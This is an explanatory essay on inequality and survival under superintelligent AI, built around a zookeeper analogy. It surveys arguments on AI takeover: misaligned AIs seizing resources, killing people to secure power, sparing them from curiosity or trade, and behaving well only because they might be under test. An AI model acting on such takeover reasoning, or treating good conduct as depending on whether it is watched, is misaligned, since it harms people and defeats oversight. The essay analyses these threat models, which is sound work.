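# Abundance under superintelligent AI and the zookeeper comparison

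## The argument and the zoo comparison

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) quotes a similar definition from a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, who uses the word for a mind far ahead of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Much writing about superintelligence concerns whether humanity would survive it. A smaller argument assumes that humanity would, and concerns what would then happen to the differences between people, such as who is rich, who has the good job and who gives the orders.

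On one view, differences in wealth would stop mattering. Superintelligent machines would produce enough for everyone, and they would care no more about who used to be a billionaire than a zookeeper cares about which ape used to lead the troop.

### The four steps

Different writers supply different parts of this view. Put together, it goes like this:

1. People survive the arrival of superintelligence.
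2. Output per person becomes enormous.
3. At that level of output, wealth, job and office stop mattering.
4. The AI has no reason to favour the people who are on top now.

Survival depends a good deal on alignment, which means making an AI's aims match the aims somebody meant it to have. Sparrow describes this as the "Friendly AI" problem of ensuring that the descendants of the first AI people build stay sympathetic to humanity and keep serving its interests, or at least considering them. Whose intentions count is a separate question. An AI could be perfectly aligned with the wishes of one company's board and still give everyone else reason to worry.

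The claim about output is that the world reaches post-scarcity, a condition in which the goods that meet human needs are so plentiful that they can be free to all. They may still not reach everyone, because output per person is an average. If machines bake 1,000 loaves for ten people, output is 100 loaves per person, even if one person gets 991 and the other nine get one each.

Step three is about rank, an individual's place in a group's order of priority, among animals or people. Rank determines who gets served first, which matters a great deal in a shortage but much less when there is plenty for the last person in the queue. The exception is what economists call positional goods, which are valuable because their owner has more or better than other people do, such as the best view or first place in a race. Producing more of other goods doesn't increase their supply. The blogger Scott Alexander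 allows for this in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay. He suggests that very old artifacts or land on Earth might survive as prestige goods in a world with nothing else left to buy, though he doesn't find that "a particularly malign form of inequality". He also imagines people moving into virtual worlds, where anyone who missed being the richest person around could live in a simulation where they were.

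The claim that wealth stops mattering and the claim that the AI plays no favourites can partly substitute for each other. If wealth stopped mattering, an unfair AI would do little harm, because the extra it gave its favourites would buy them nothing worth having. If the AI shared all goods evenly, wealth would stop dividing people even in a world no richer than today's. Someone who doubts one claim can therefore still get most of the way to the conclusion through the other, which makes the argument stronger than it first looks. This doesn't work for positional goods, because nobody can share out first place evenly. The argument also depends on the claim that humans survive, and no other claim can substitute for that one.

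### Ten apes and a keeper

Suppose ten apes live together and one male dominates the rest. Each ape needs two kilos of food a day, so the group needs twenty. On a bad day they find only fourteen. The dominant male eats first and the others follow in order of rank, so the three lowest-ranked apes get nothing.

In a zoo, a keeper brings the apes sixty kilos of food every morning. The dominant male still pushes to the front, but he can only eat so much, and the lowest-ranking ape gets its fill an hour later. Dominance no longer brings an advantage, at least in food. The keeper gains nothing from having this male on top rather than another and would do nothing to keep him there.

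The zookeeper comparison sums up the whole argument, but it assumes that people survive, because a zookeeper must have animals to keep. It therefore can't count as evidence that people would survive, only as a way of thinking about what happens if they do.

The story so far also includes very little about how the keeper uses its power. "Keeper" here means whoever has final power over the group's food, space and numbers.

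Perhaps the keeper feeds all ten apes equally, setting out ten equal portions and staying until each ape has eaten its own. This is the version that makes the argument comforting, and it directly supports step four. It works even when food is short, since fourteen kilos split ten ways gives each ape 1.4 kilos, which leaves them all a bit hungry but fed. But it requires more than a keeper who doesn't care about rank, because such a keeper wouldn't bother to guard the bowls. This keeper follows a rule of impartial allocation, which gives no weight to who an ape is or how powerful it was before, and she is willing to enforce the rule against a large and angry male.

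The keeper might instead drop the sixty kilos of food over the wall and leave. No ape starves, so the claim about plenty holds, but the ranking among the apes doesn't change. The dominant male keeps the best sleeping place and gets first pick of anything the keeper doesn't deliver in bulk. If the delivery ever falls back to fourteen kilos, the same three apes go hungry. Whether rank still matters now depends on how much the apes care about sleeping places.

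This hands-off keeper is a problem for the argument because she fully satisfies step four: she has no reason either to favour the male or to unseat him. The human equivalent would be an AI that feeds and houses everybody but leaves land ownership, shareholdings and parliaments unchanged. To conclude that those favoured by the old order would lose their advantage, the argument must assume not only that the AI has no favourites, but also that it wants to level things and will make some effort to do so.

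The other possibility is that the zoo has human owners and the keeper does what they say. Even if she is equally fond of all ten apes, the big male gets the good enclosure if the owners want him on the posters. The comparison is slightly strange here because the AI's owners (a company, a government or a handful of individuals) would be humans themselves, the equivalent of apes in the enclosure, with relatives, rivals and financial interests. The AI would then have a strong reason to favour some of the people now on top, because they would have told it to. Strictly speaking, those people would be the keeper, and the AI would only carry out their instructions.

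A zoo with owners can still provide plenty, so the claim about abundance still holds. Step four fails unless the owners decide to share evenly. Step three may also fail, because if a few people can cut off everyone else's supply, being in their favor becomes a kind of rank that matters more than money does today.

### Step four in recent writing

Alexander comes closest to stating step four plainly, though he doubts it. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he responds to a forecast that superintelligence will permanently freeze today's distribution of wealth, and he lists eight reasons it might not. One is that the first superintelligences could be so well aligned that they "rule over us like benevolent gods" and start "leveling out our petty differences and inequalities". He adds a gentler variant in which the AIs let wealthy people enjoy their relative status for another generation or two, so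 they don't feel robbed, while the world gradually moves to post-scarcity.

Alexander isn't optimistic about this. The AIs could only do it if their makers told them to follow their own moral judgment instead of listening to humans, and it is always in an AI company's interest to tell the AI to follow the company. Governments could step in, but they have the same motive to tell the AI to follow them. Even a selfless company might hesitate, since nobody knows exactly how well aligned an AI is, and the company might want an off switch in case it tried something crazy. He thinks most scenarios where the benevolent gods do appear require some objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent being finds compelling, even one programmed to want something else.

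In the zoo comparison, Alexander expects some people to be owners. He isn't pessimistic about equality, though, because he finds it "pretty likely" that governments will keep enough control for ordinary democratic rules to still apply, and that voters faced with immortal, unemployed plutocrats will tax them. Voters would then be reducing inequality themselves, and the AI's indifference to human rank would play no part.

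A narrower version of step four appears in the debate over whether property rights will survive superintelligence. If they do, shares in AI companies might one day buy whole galaxies. Some sceptics reply that an AI with the good of humanity at heart would have no reason to protect the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. This seems right, since who owns what on a given day is partly luck, and an AI that cared about everyone equally wouldn't treat it as sacred. But these sceptics assume an AI built to serve everybody. An AI built to serve the firm that made it might protect the existing distribution, and if Alexander is right about incentives, firms will build the obedient kind.

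### Pets, gorillas and zoos

People have compared humans under AI to animals under humans for more than fifty years, and the comparison has usually been a warning.

The best-known early example is a remark about pets. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported for *Life* magazine on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and along the way interviewed Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, at MIT. The remark comes in a passage about a computer that runs a nation's economy or its nuclear defences and starts to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Once computers had control, Minsky says there, people might never get it back and would survive at the machines' sufferance. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." So being a pet was the good outcome, and the bad one was destruction. (Sparrow, who takes the line as his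 starting point, thinks the good outcome is bad enough, since the pet of a kind owner still isn't free.)

An early form of the abundance argument appears in the same article. The AI researchers Darrach consulted agreed that a machine with human-level intelligence was coming and could wipe out war and poverty, and Darrach wrote of computers freeing billions of people to do more or less as they pleased. But Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, feared that masses of people might succumb to "the diseases of leisure".

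The quotation may be unreliable. Darrach also quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him on that forecast, but it is unclear whether he also disputed the remark about pets. McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, credits the robot's fame to "some scurrilous publicity", presumably meaning articles like this one. Darrach also calls Alan Turing "Ronald", which is another reason to doubt his accuracy. The wording of the remark varies too. American Heritage (2001) gives a bleaker version and connects it with 1967: "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." It is safest to say that *Life* attributed the remark to Minsky.

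The "gorilla problem" is a newer image from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019). Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, explains that it compares the gorillas' position in a world that humans run with the position humans might have in a world with superior AI. According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of today's gorillas also happened to produce the line that led to humans, a physically weaker but much cleverer species, about ten million years ago. Humans and gorillas still share almost 98% of their genes, but gorillas have ended up at the margins.

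Unlike gorillas, who had no say in what humans would want, people who build an AI have some say in what it wants. Russell proposes using that influence to build machines that are uncertain about their true objective and therefore defer to people. If this worked, humanity would no longer be in the gorillas' position, and humans would control the zoo again. That might be very good for human survival, but the proposal leaves open which humans the machines would defer to.

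The gorilla problem concerns one species' power over another, not rank within a troop. If anything, humans are hands-off keepers of wild gorillas. People decide how much forest the gorillas have left, but have never bothered to depose a silverback, the mature male who leads a troop.

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes twelve possible futures with AI. Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. In the zookeeper scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Keeping some humans could preserve the species even if most people died.

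Tegmark also describes two happier scenarios in which an AI is in charge. Under the benevolent dictator, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The protector god is nearly omniscient and omnipotent and works to maximise human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. People who use the zoo comparison to reassure probably have in mind something closer to the benevolent dictator than to Tegmark's own zookeeper.

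Neither a contented population nor a hidden ruler implies equal shares, though. An AI could rule as the dictator or the god and still leave one person a thousand times richer than their neighbours. Three other scenarios on the list do bear on shares. In the "enslaved god", which is the zoo with owners, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce unimaginable wealth, for good or ill depending on who controls it. In the "libertarian utopia", property rights keep the peace between humans and superintelligences. In the "egalitarian utopia", people live peacefully alongside cyborgs and uploads (minds running on computers) because their society has abolished property and guarantees everyone an income. Equality in that scenario comes from a rule about property that somebody had to want and put in place.

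## Why a superintelligent AI might keep people alive

If alignment goes well, people will probably survive, since hardly anyone would build a superintelligence and ask it to kill everybody. The harder case is an AI that has aims nobody intended and is too strong to stop.

A superintelligent AI might keep people alive because it cares about them a little, profits from trading with them, finds them interesting, or worries about what would happen to it if it killed them. Each motive leads to a different kind of life for people, and for some motives, far fewer than eight billion people would be enough.

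### What it costs to spare Earth

An AI with a large appetite for energy might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement physicists call a Dyson sphere. The collectors would block Earth's light unless the AI left a gap. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, so the gap would cost the AI this fraction of its income:

1.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

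That is roughly 5 parts in 10 billion. In a seventieth of a second, the Sun gives off as much energy as Earth receives in a year. (The gap has to follow Earth around its orbit. A fixed gap along the whole orbit would cost about 4 parts in 100,000, which is a lot more but still not much.)

Keeping people alive without sparing Earth could take even less energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a human body runs on about 100 watts. All of humanity therefore needs about 800 billion watts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, ignoring the losses in turning light into food.

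In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks the main drawback for the AIs of keeping people alive would be delay. An AI industry growing at full speed might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, so it would have to slow down to move people to safety first. He guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually reach. Preserving Earth itself would take more resources than moving people into shelters, and shelters would take more than uploading people, which might use a trillionth of what the AIs could reach.

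So by any estimate, sparing people would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. Some optimists think this is enough to keep us safe, because the solar system is big and a superintelligence would have little need for one small planet. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he still won't, because his wealth does almost nothing to make him want to. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that billionaires give money away. He argues that a low price only matters to someone who wants what is being sold, which seems right.

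### The jungle

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans works out what happens when an agent like this has all the power. He borrows a model of an economy called the jungle, in which any agent can take whatever a weaker agent has instead of buying it. The stronger agent loses nothing by doing so, and the weaker ones can't band together.

Gans adds an AI that is stronger than the strongest human. The AI takes all the world's resources unless it runs out of uses for them first, in which case people keep the rest.

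Suppose the world contains 100 tonnes of useful material and the AI has no use for more than 70. Like the hands-off keeper, the AI doesn't care how people divide the other 30, so the strongest people take what they want first. If the strongest person wants 25 tonnes, the next strongest gets the last 5 and everyone else gets nothing.

The resources that a superintelligent AI leaves to people may not last. Gans uses the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. With today's technology it needs metal and has no use for wood, so people could keep the forests. But it can spend resources on research into making paperclips from other materials, and it will continue until one more unit of research yields only one more unit of usable material. People are then left with the materials that aren't worth learning to use.

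Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligences in general would ever have enough resources to be satisfied. If a company built an AI that retired to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, it would consider that AI a failure and build another. An AI with a hundred aims would keep seeking energy if even one of them always benefited from a bit more. Even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work. These arguments make it unwise to rely on every superintelligence being easily satisfied, though they don't prove that any particular one would be greedy.

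Gans does find one case in which the AI doesn't take everything. Suppose a paperclip-making AI starts with no power and can gain it only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gathering power. The second AI would be stronger and would take the first one's resources. A clever paperclip maker would foresee this and never switch the second AI on. It would stay weak and have to trade for its materials, so people would end up no worse off. But this only works if the paperclip maker can't make itself stronger while keeping its own goals. Gans says he can't settle whether it could. If it could, it would take everything.

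### Slight concern

The AI in the jungle gives people no weight at all. How much weight would it need to give them?

Suppose the AI values all the energy it collects from the Sun at 10 billion points, which makes Earth's share of sunlight worth about 5. It would let that light reach Earth if it valued human survival at 6 points, but would take the light if it valued human survival at 4. Slight concern for people is therefore enough only if it outweighs what the AI could do with the sunlight, which carries several thousand times as much power as humanity uses today.

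In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov expects humans to permanently lose control over the future ("disempowerment"), but thinks AIs will probably care enough to keep them alive. He thinks people may well live comfortably on a tiny fraction of what the AIs have. Language models learn from human writing, and their developers make some effort to give them decent values. This could leave AIs about as concerned for people as people would be for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has drawn a similar comparison with human niceness towards animals, according to the LessWrong post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* It remains unclear how far AI minds would resemble human ones in this respect.

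Nesov also thinks people would benefit from being useless to a mature superintelligence. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers get something out of them, and getting more out of them makes their lives worse. A superintelligence would have no such reason to make people's lives worse, and once it had set some resources aside for them, it might as well use those resources well.

In the discussion below the post, Nesov agrees that the argument doesn't work without this minimal concern, and mentions an unpleasant way to satisfy it. A stingy AI could keep humanity's genetic data and the contents of the internet, clear the planet, and restart the species when convenient. Humanity would have a future, but everyone alive today would be dead.

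Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. In a question-and-answer session with the Bankless podcast, he grants that a very small amount of care would be enough for an AI to spare people. But he thinks getting an AI to care a tiny bit is as hard as getting it to care completely, just as running Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time still requires writing all of Windows 11.

He and Nate Soares develop the point on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI with billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want. Even if the AI devoted a billionth of the universe to that preference, they expect its other preferences to distort it. Just as human conservationists might remove the nastier parasites from nature if they could, an AI might want to change some things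 about humans. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts.

The nematode example is far-fetched, but the worry behind it is serious because "caring about people" can mean many different aims. Respect for the wishes of people who already exist is a fairly simple kind of concern that would rule out most of the bad cases. Greenblatt thinks it is natural enough to be plausible. In the comments on his notes, he says an AI that cared a little could well decline to upload people who regard uploading as death, since keeping their bodies alive would take only slightly more resources.

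Greenblatt puts the chance that a misaligned AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. Most of this comes from the possibility that someone else, such as aliens, would reward the AI for doing so, and the rest from the AI's own concern for people. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, be racing rivals, or never get around to such a minor task. He also allows for deaths during the takeover itself. Overall, if misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, with about a 25% chance that everyone does. He describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies. Nobody has observed a superintelligence make this choice,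 so both views are educated guesses about how training affects an AI's values.

Of these motives, only concern for individual people gives the AI a direct reason to keep all eight billion alive. If the AI cares about the species instead, the people in one well-stocked shelter might be enough to preserve it.

### Trade

A superintelligent AI could also keep people alive because they are worth more to it alive than dead. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) applies the economics of bandits and autocrats to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

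Thompson starts with an AI that governments can still punish. It buys its zinc instead of stealing it, as long as the punishment is harsh and people would rather pay for enforcement than put up with theft. He then supposes that the AI becomes so strong that nobody can punish it or escape from it. Such an AI effectively owns all future human output, which gives it a reason not to ruin its property.

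In a made-up example, an AI that seizes everything gets 100 tonnes of zinc this year but only 10 tonnes in each later year, because people who have just lost everything see little point in mining. If it instead taxes people and leaves them enough to make mining worthwhile, it gets 60 tonnes every year. The better choice depends on the AI's patience, δ (delta), which is how much one tonne next year is worth to it today.

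- At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 60 + 30 + 15 and so on, which adds up to 120. Seizing is worth 100 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 110. The AI taxes.
- At δ = 0.4, taxing is worth 100 and seizing about 107. The AI seizes.

Write S for what it gets by seizing everything, T for the yearly tax, and s for what it gets each year after a seizure. Thompson's condition for taxing is then

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

which in this example is 40 ÷ 90, or about 0.44. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because software with backups doesn't die of old age and nearly all of its life lies ahead of it. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers favour as a safety measure, could backfire by turning a taxman into a looter.

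The same arithmetic applies if people can flee to a rival AI's territory, since an AI that takes too much loses its miners. Thompson finds some hope even when the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can refuse to mine more than they need for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and a moderately patient AI will then pay them for zinc before they mine it.

All of this depends on the AI needing something that people make. Suppose that after seizing the mines, it fills them with its own machines and gets 70 tonnes a year instead of 10. Seizing the mines now leaves it better off in the first year and every year after. The formula gives a minimum δ of 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33, but δ can't be higher than 1, so no amount of patience will protect the miners. Patience may even hurt them, because a patient AI is more willing to wait for its machines to raise output.

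Thompson's defence is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains from trade. The AI might be better than people at mining, but its time is worth more on interstellar engineering, so it leaves the mining to them. Yudkowsky accepts the principle and gives an example in which Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. To get 30 of each on its own, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

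But the example assumes the Sylvanians stay, when Freedonia might do better to get rid of them and use their land. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, but a horse that earns $10 a day and eats $12 of hay loses its owner money. People also need food, land and sunlight. Trade can keep them alive only if what they make is worth more to the AI than what its own machines could make with the same land and sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if that were true, and for a mature superintelligence he is probably right. Thompson's argument works best for an earlier period, when AIs are already powerful but still depend on human miners, electricians and chip factories.

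Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, the way a factory pollutes a river, and that people could then pay it to stop. But it's hard to see what they would pay with if the AI needs nothing from them.

When trade does give an AI a reason to keep people alive, it does so only for people whose work covers their upkeep. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raised output. By the same logic, the owner would stop providing them to people whose output they didn't raise, such as the retired.

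### Curiosity, and life as an exhibit

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, has proposed to make AI safe by having it care above all about truth and curiosity. People produce truths and are interesting, so a curious AI should want to keep them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this on their website, in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, by considering an AI that loves symmetry instead of truth. It might treasure people for their symmetrical bodies and the many wheels they make, but it could rearrange the same atoms into something far more symmetrical. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. Being the best way to get eggs hasn't been good for hens, which farmers have bred to lay faster and packed into miserable conditions to produce cheap eggs.

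They argue more generally that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient way to achieve any other goal. Some people hope that an AI would value human points of view for their variety. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the same website, replies that a superintelligence could design artificial minds that are much more varied than humans and need fewer resources to run.

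A zoo looks like a counterexample, because visitors who come to see a gorilla don't want a more symmetrical robot instead. An AI might keep people as exhibits for the same reason.

The objection that an AI could make something better than the existing population depends on what it wants from the exhibit. If it wants information about how evolved minds behave, the objection applies in full, because recordings, simulations and specially bred humans would probably teach it more than eight billion people going about their lives. The objection is much weaker if the AI wants the originals. Museums pay enormous sums for an original painting when a good copy would look the same, and an AI that valued originals in this way couldn't satisfy itself by manufacturing something better. Rich and powerful agents do sometimes go to great trouble over old things that have no practical use. One commenter on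 Nesov's post mentions that Jeff Bezos had the Apollo 11 rocket engines raised from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian.

But the engines went to a museum and won't fly again. As the commenter says, the thing being rescued doesn't get to choose what happens to it. A collector has no reason to keep more specimens than the collection needs. An AI that collected humans might prefer them frozen, or living exactly as people did in 2026. So the objection leaves survival as exhibits possible but rules out most of what would make it appealing, including any assurance that the people alive today would be among those kept. An AI would also need a fairly specific taste to want original humans at all.

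### Caution

An AI that didn't care about people or benefit from them might still think it unwise to kill them. Kanad Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) collects the arguments in a letter to future AIs, based on an earlier letter by James Miller and others. The AI might be inside a simulation its makers are using to test it. Its makers might have hidden a safeguard in a part of its mind that it can't inspect, or there might be an undetected rival AI that sides with humanity. Aliens might one day judge it by how it treated its creators, and so might the AIs it creates, which will be hard to control from light-years away. Or it might discover a use for people later, when bringing them back would take more resources than keeping them alive would have.

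These worries wouldn't all lead the AI to keep the same number of people. If it only wants to keep its options open, a small colony would be enough, or perhaps just records good enough to rebuild one. *Living with AGI*, an essay first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines people as emergency caretakers in case the AI breaks down, and concludes that the AI would keep the population small and strictly controlled. A counter-letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, admits that some of the arguments for preserving humanity justify keeping only far fewer humans than are alive now.

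An AI that fears it is being tested has to be more generous. It doesn't know what the examiner is looking for, so the safest course is to leave people roughly as it found them and treat them well. Apart from real concern for people, this is probably the best motive it could have. It only works if the AI thinks the examiner is more likely to like humans than not, but that seems reasonable, since humans would be the most obvious people to set the test.

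Caution can also give an AI a reason to kill people. Those who could still launch missiles or build a competing AI are a danger to it, and Greenblatt notes that an AI without total dominance might hold on to power more easily by exterminating most people. A stronger AI has less to fear from people, which removes that reason for killing them. But it may also become confident that it faces no hidden safeguard, rival or examiner, and then caution no longer gives it a reason to keep people alive.

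## How much there would be to share

The next claim is that, if people survive, output per person will be so large that the goods people need could be free to everyone. This looks fairly strong as a forecast of what machines could make, but weaker as a forecast of what people would receive. It also doesn't cover things like land, which machines can't make.

### Machines that build machines

Suppose a workshop has 100 sewing machines and 100 people to run them. A 101st machine adds nothing, because nobody is free to run it. This is roughly why today's rich economies grow slowly, since they could build far more machines but can't build the workers to run them.

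Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes this as Y = A F(K, L), where output Y depends on technology A, capital K (machines and buildings) and labour L. Once AI and robots can do any work a person can, the formula becomes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for the machines that do human work. Factories can make both K and M. The workshop can therefore add a robot for every new sewing machine, and some of the robots can build more robots. In a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation within 20 years eventually raises growth to 18% a year. Output then doubles about every four years, compared with every 35 years at the 2% growth of their business-as-usual case.

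Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects much faster growth. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. He calculates that if robots did the work and all output went into growth, these industries could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because there would be no one to staff extra factories.

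Binder's estimate assumes no new technology beyond the AI itself. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a more cautious figure of just under six months, which could still let the robot population double within months. It also notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days. Physics therefore allows very fast copying, although copying robots, unlike duckweed, requires building chip factories first.

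Some tasks might not be automated. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers, because everyone who used to do the other nineteen could switch to that one.

The boom would start slowly. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Before the robots arrive, AI might raise output by directing human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* puts the total gain at about tenfold, based on guesses that workers would become twice as productive, organisations would run three times as well and twice as many people would do manual work. Because the total comes from multiplying three guesses, it could easily be far off.

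Ordinary manufacturing could also produce a great many robots, even if robots never built each other. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that there would be as many androids as people by 2050 if the android population grew by 73.5% a year from 2025, about a millionfold increase over the period. Androids could matter to the economy long before then if each one produced more than a human worker.

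The forecasts differ a lot, but the claim of abundance doesn't depend on the fastest one. After 30 years of growth at 18% a year, output would be about 140 times its starting level.

### What runs out first

Minerals probably wouldn't stop this growth. Binder finds that ores could become far more expensive without slowing the economy much, because mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. If people also gave up coal and gas to protect the climate, they would need solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead, and output would double closer to every two years.

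A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from Binder's longer technical series, raises gold and silver as a possible exception. By the commenter's estimate, extracting today's supply from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Electronics makers would use less gold as its price rose, but it's unclear how much less they could use. Industry has some room to reduce its energy use. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares the energy industry uses to make 123 materials with the thermodynamic minimum, and current use is higher.

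Engineers can do least about heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put human energy use at about 180,000 terawatt-hours a year, which is about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface. Their rough formula for the resulting warming is

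ΔT ≈ T × Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S)

Here T is Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square metre). Today's waste heat warms Earth by about a hundredth of a degree.

In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Shulman suggests that Earth could support about a million watts per person, some 400 times present use. A human-sized robot as efficient as the human body would use 100 watts, and an artificial brain as efficient as a human one would use 20, so each person's million watts could power 10,000 such robots or 50,000 such brains.

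If all this energy came from fusion reactors, Q would be about 16 watts per square metre, and the formula would give about 5°C of warming. Solar panels would cause less warming, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed Earth anyway. With panels that reflect 10% of the light, the warming would be at least 1°C. But even perfect panels would take an area of land or sea nearly the size of Africa from other uses.

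Balbi and Lingam calculate that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, waste heat would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. That growth amounts to about 14 doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the same point in about 14 years. Cutting waste heat tenfold would delay this by just over three years.

Long before then, industry would have to slow down or leave Earth. Shulman says the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth. Computers in orbit could design drugs and send the results back. Waste heat therefore limits the amount of machinery people can have around them much more than the amount of thinking that machines can do for them.

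### Plenty is still scarce

Korinek accepts that AI may bring great abundance, but he expects scarcity in the economist's sense to remain. Economists call a good scarce if its price is above zero, because using it for one purpose leaves less for another. By this definition, bread is scarce even when every shop has piles of it. His example is the choice between spending $100 million on training an AI system and spending it on relieving hunger in Africa. An economy a thousand times richer would still face such choices, but with larger sums.

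Korinek's point is compatible with the claim about plenty, and refutes only the stronger idea that abundance would make decisions about how to use resources unnecessary. Cities already let people drink from public fountains, although pumping and cleaning the water costs money, and a rich enough world could treat food and housing the same way. But someone would have to choose to do it, and the same energy could also run another data centre.

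Korinek also disputes the idea that everything would get cheaper. If a house used to trade for one robot and now trades for ten, robots have become cheaper relative to houses, which means houses have become more expensive relative to robots. He thinks computers, robots and human labour may fall in price relative to housing, energy and food. Factories can't make more land, though builders can stack homes on top of each other. Factories also can't make more positional goods, such as original paintings.

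### When land gets dearer

Cheaper production doesn't always push up the price of what stays scarce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when it does. The model has a good that machines make, something in fixed supply, and a basic resource that people can either feed into production or use directly. Call them bread, land and energy. People own the land and energy and trade with each other. Song's main result is

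p × S = (β ÷ γ) × (M − q × X)

The left side is the total amount people pay for land, which is the price p times the amount S. On the right, M is all the energy, q is the energy needed to make one loaf, and X is the number of loaves. β measures how much people care about land, and γ measures how much they care about using energy directly. Energy that the bakeries don't need is left for direct use, and the more of it people have, the more they bid for land.

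Suppose there are 100 units of energy and 10 plots of land, and β equals γ. At first a loaf takes 1 unit of energy and people eat 60 loaves. That leaves 40 units, so a plot costs 4 units of energy. Then automation cuts the energy per loaf to a quarter of a unit.

- If people eat 80 loaves, the bakeries use 20 units. That leaves 80, and a plot costs 8.
- If people eat 240 loaves, the bakeries use 60 units, as before. A plot still costs 4.
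- If people eat 320 loaves, the bakeries use 80 units. That leaves 20, and a plot costs 2.

Land gets more expensive when people's consumption of bread grows by less than the bakeries' productivity. Slower growth in consumption seems safe to assume for real bread, since few people could eat four times as much. It's less safe to assume for computing, because people keep finding new uses for it. Song therefore calls a good abundant only if supplying all that people want of it takes a vanishing share of resources, however low its price per unit.

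Once people have bought their bread, each person's share of the land in use is a weighted average of their share of land ownership and their share of the leftover energy. Suppose the two count equally. Ann owns 90% of the land and Ben owns 10%, and each has half of the leftover energy. Ann then uses 70% of the land and Ben uses 30%. If Ann also had 90% of the leftover energy, she would use 90% of the land. Bread would be just as cheap for Ben, but he would use only 10% of the land.

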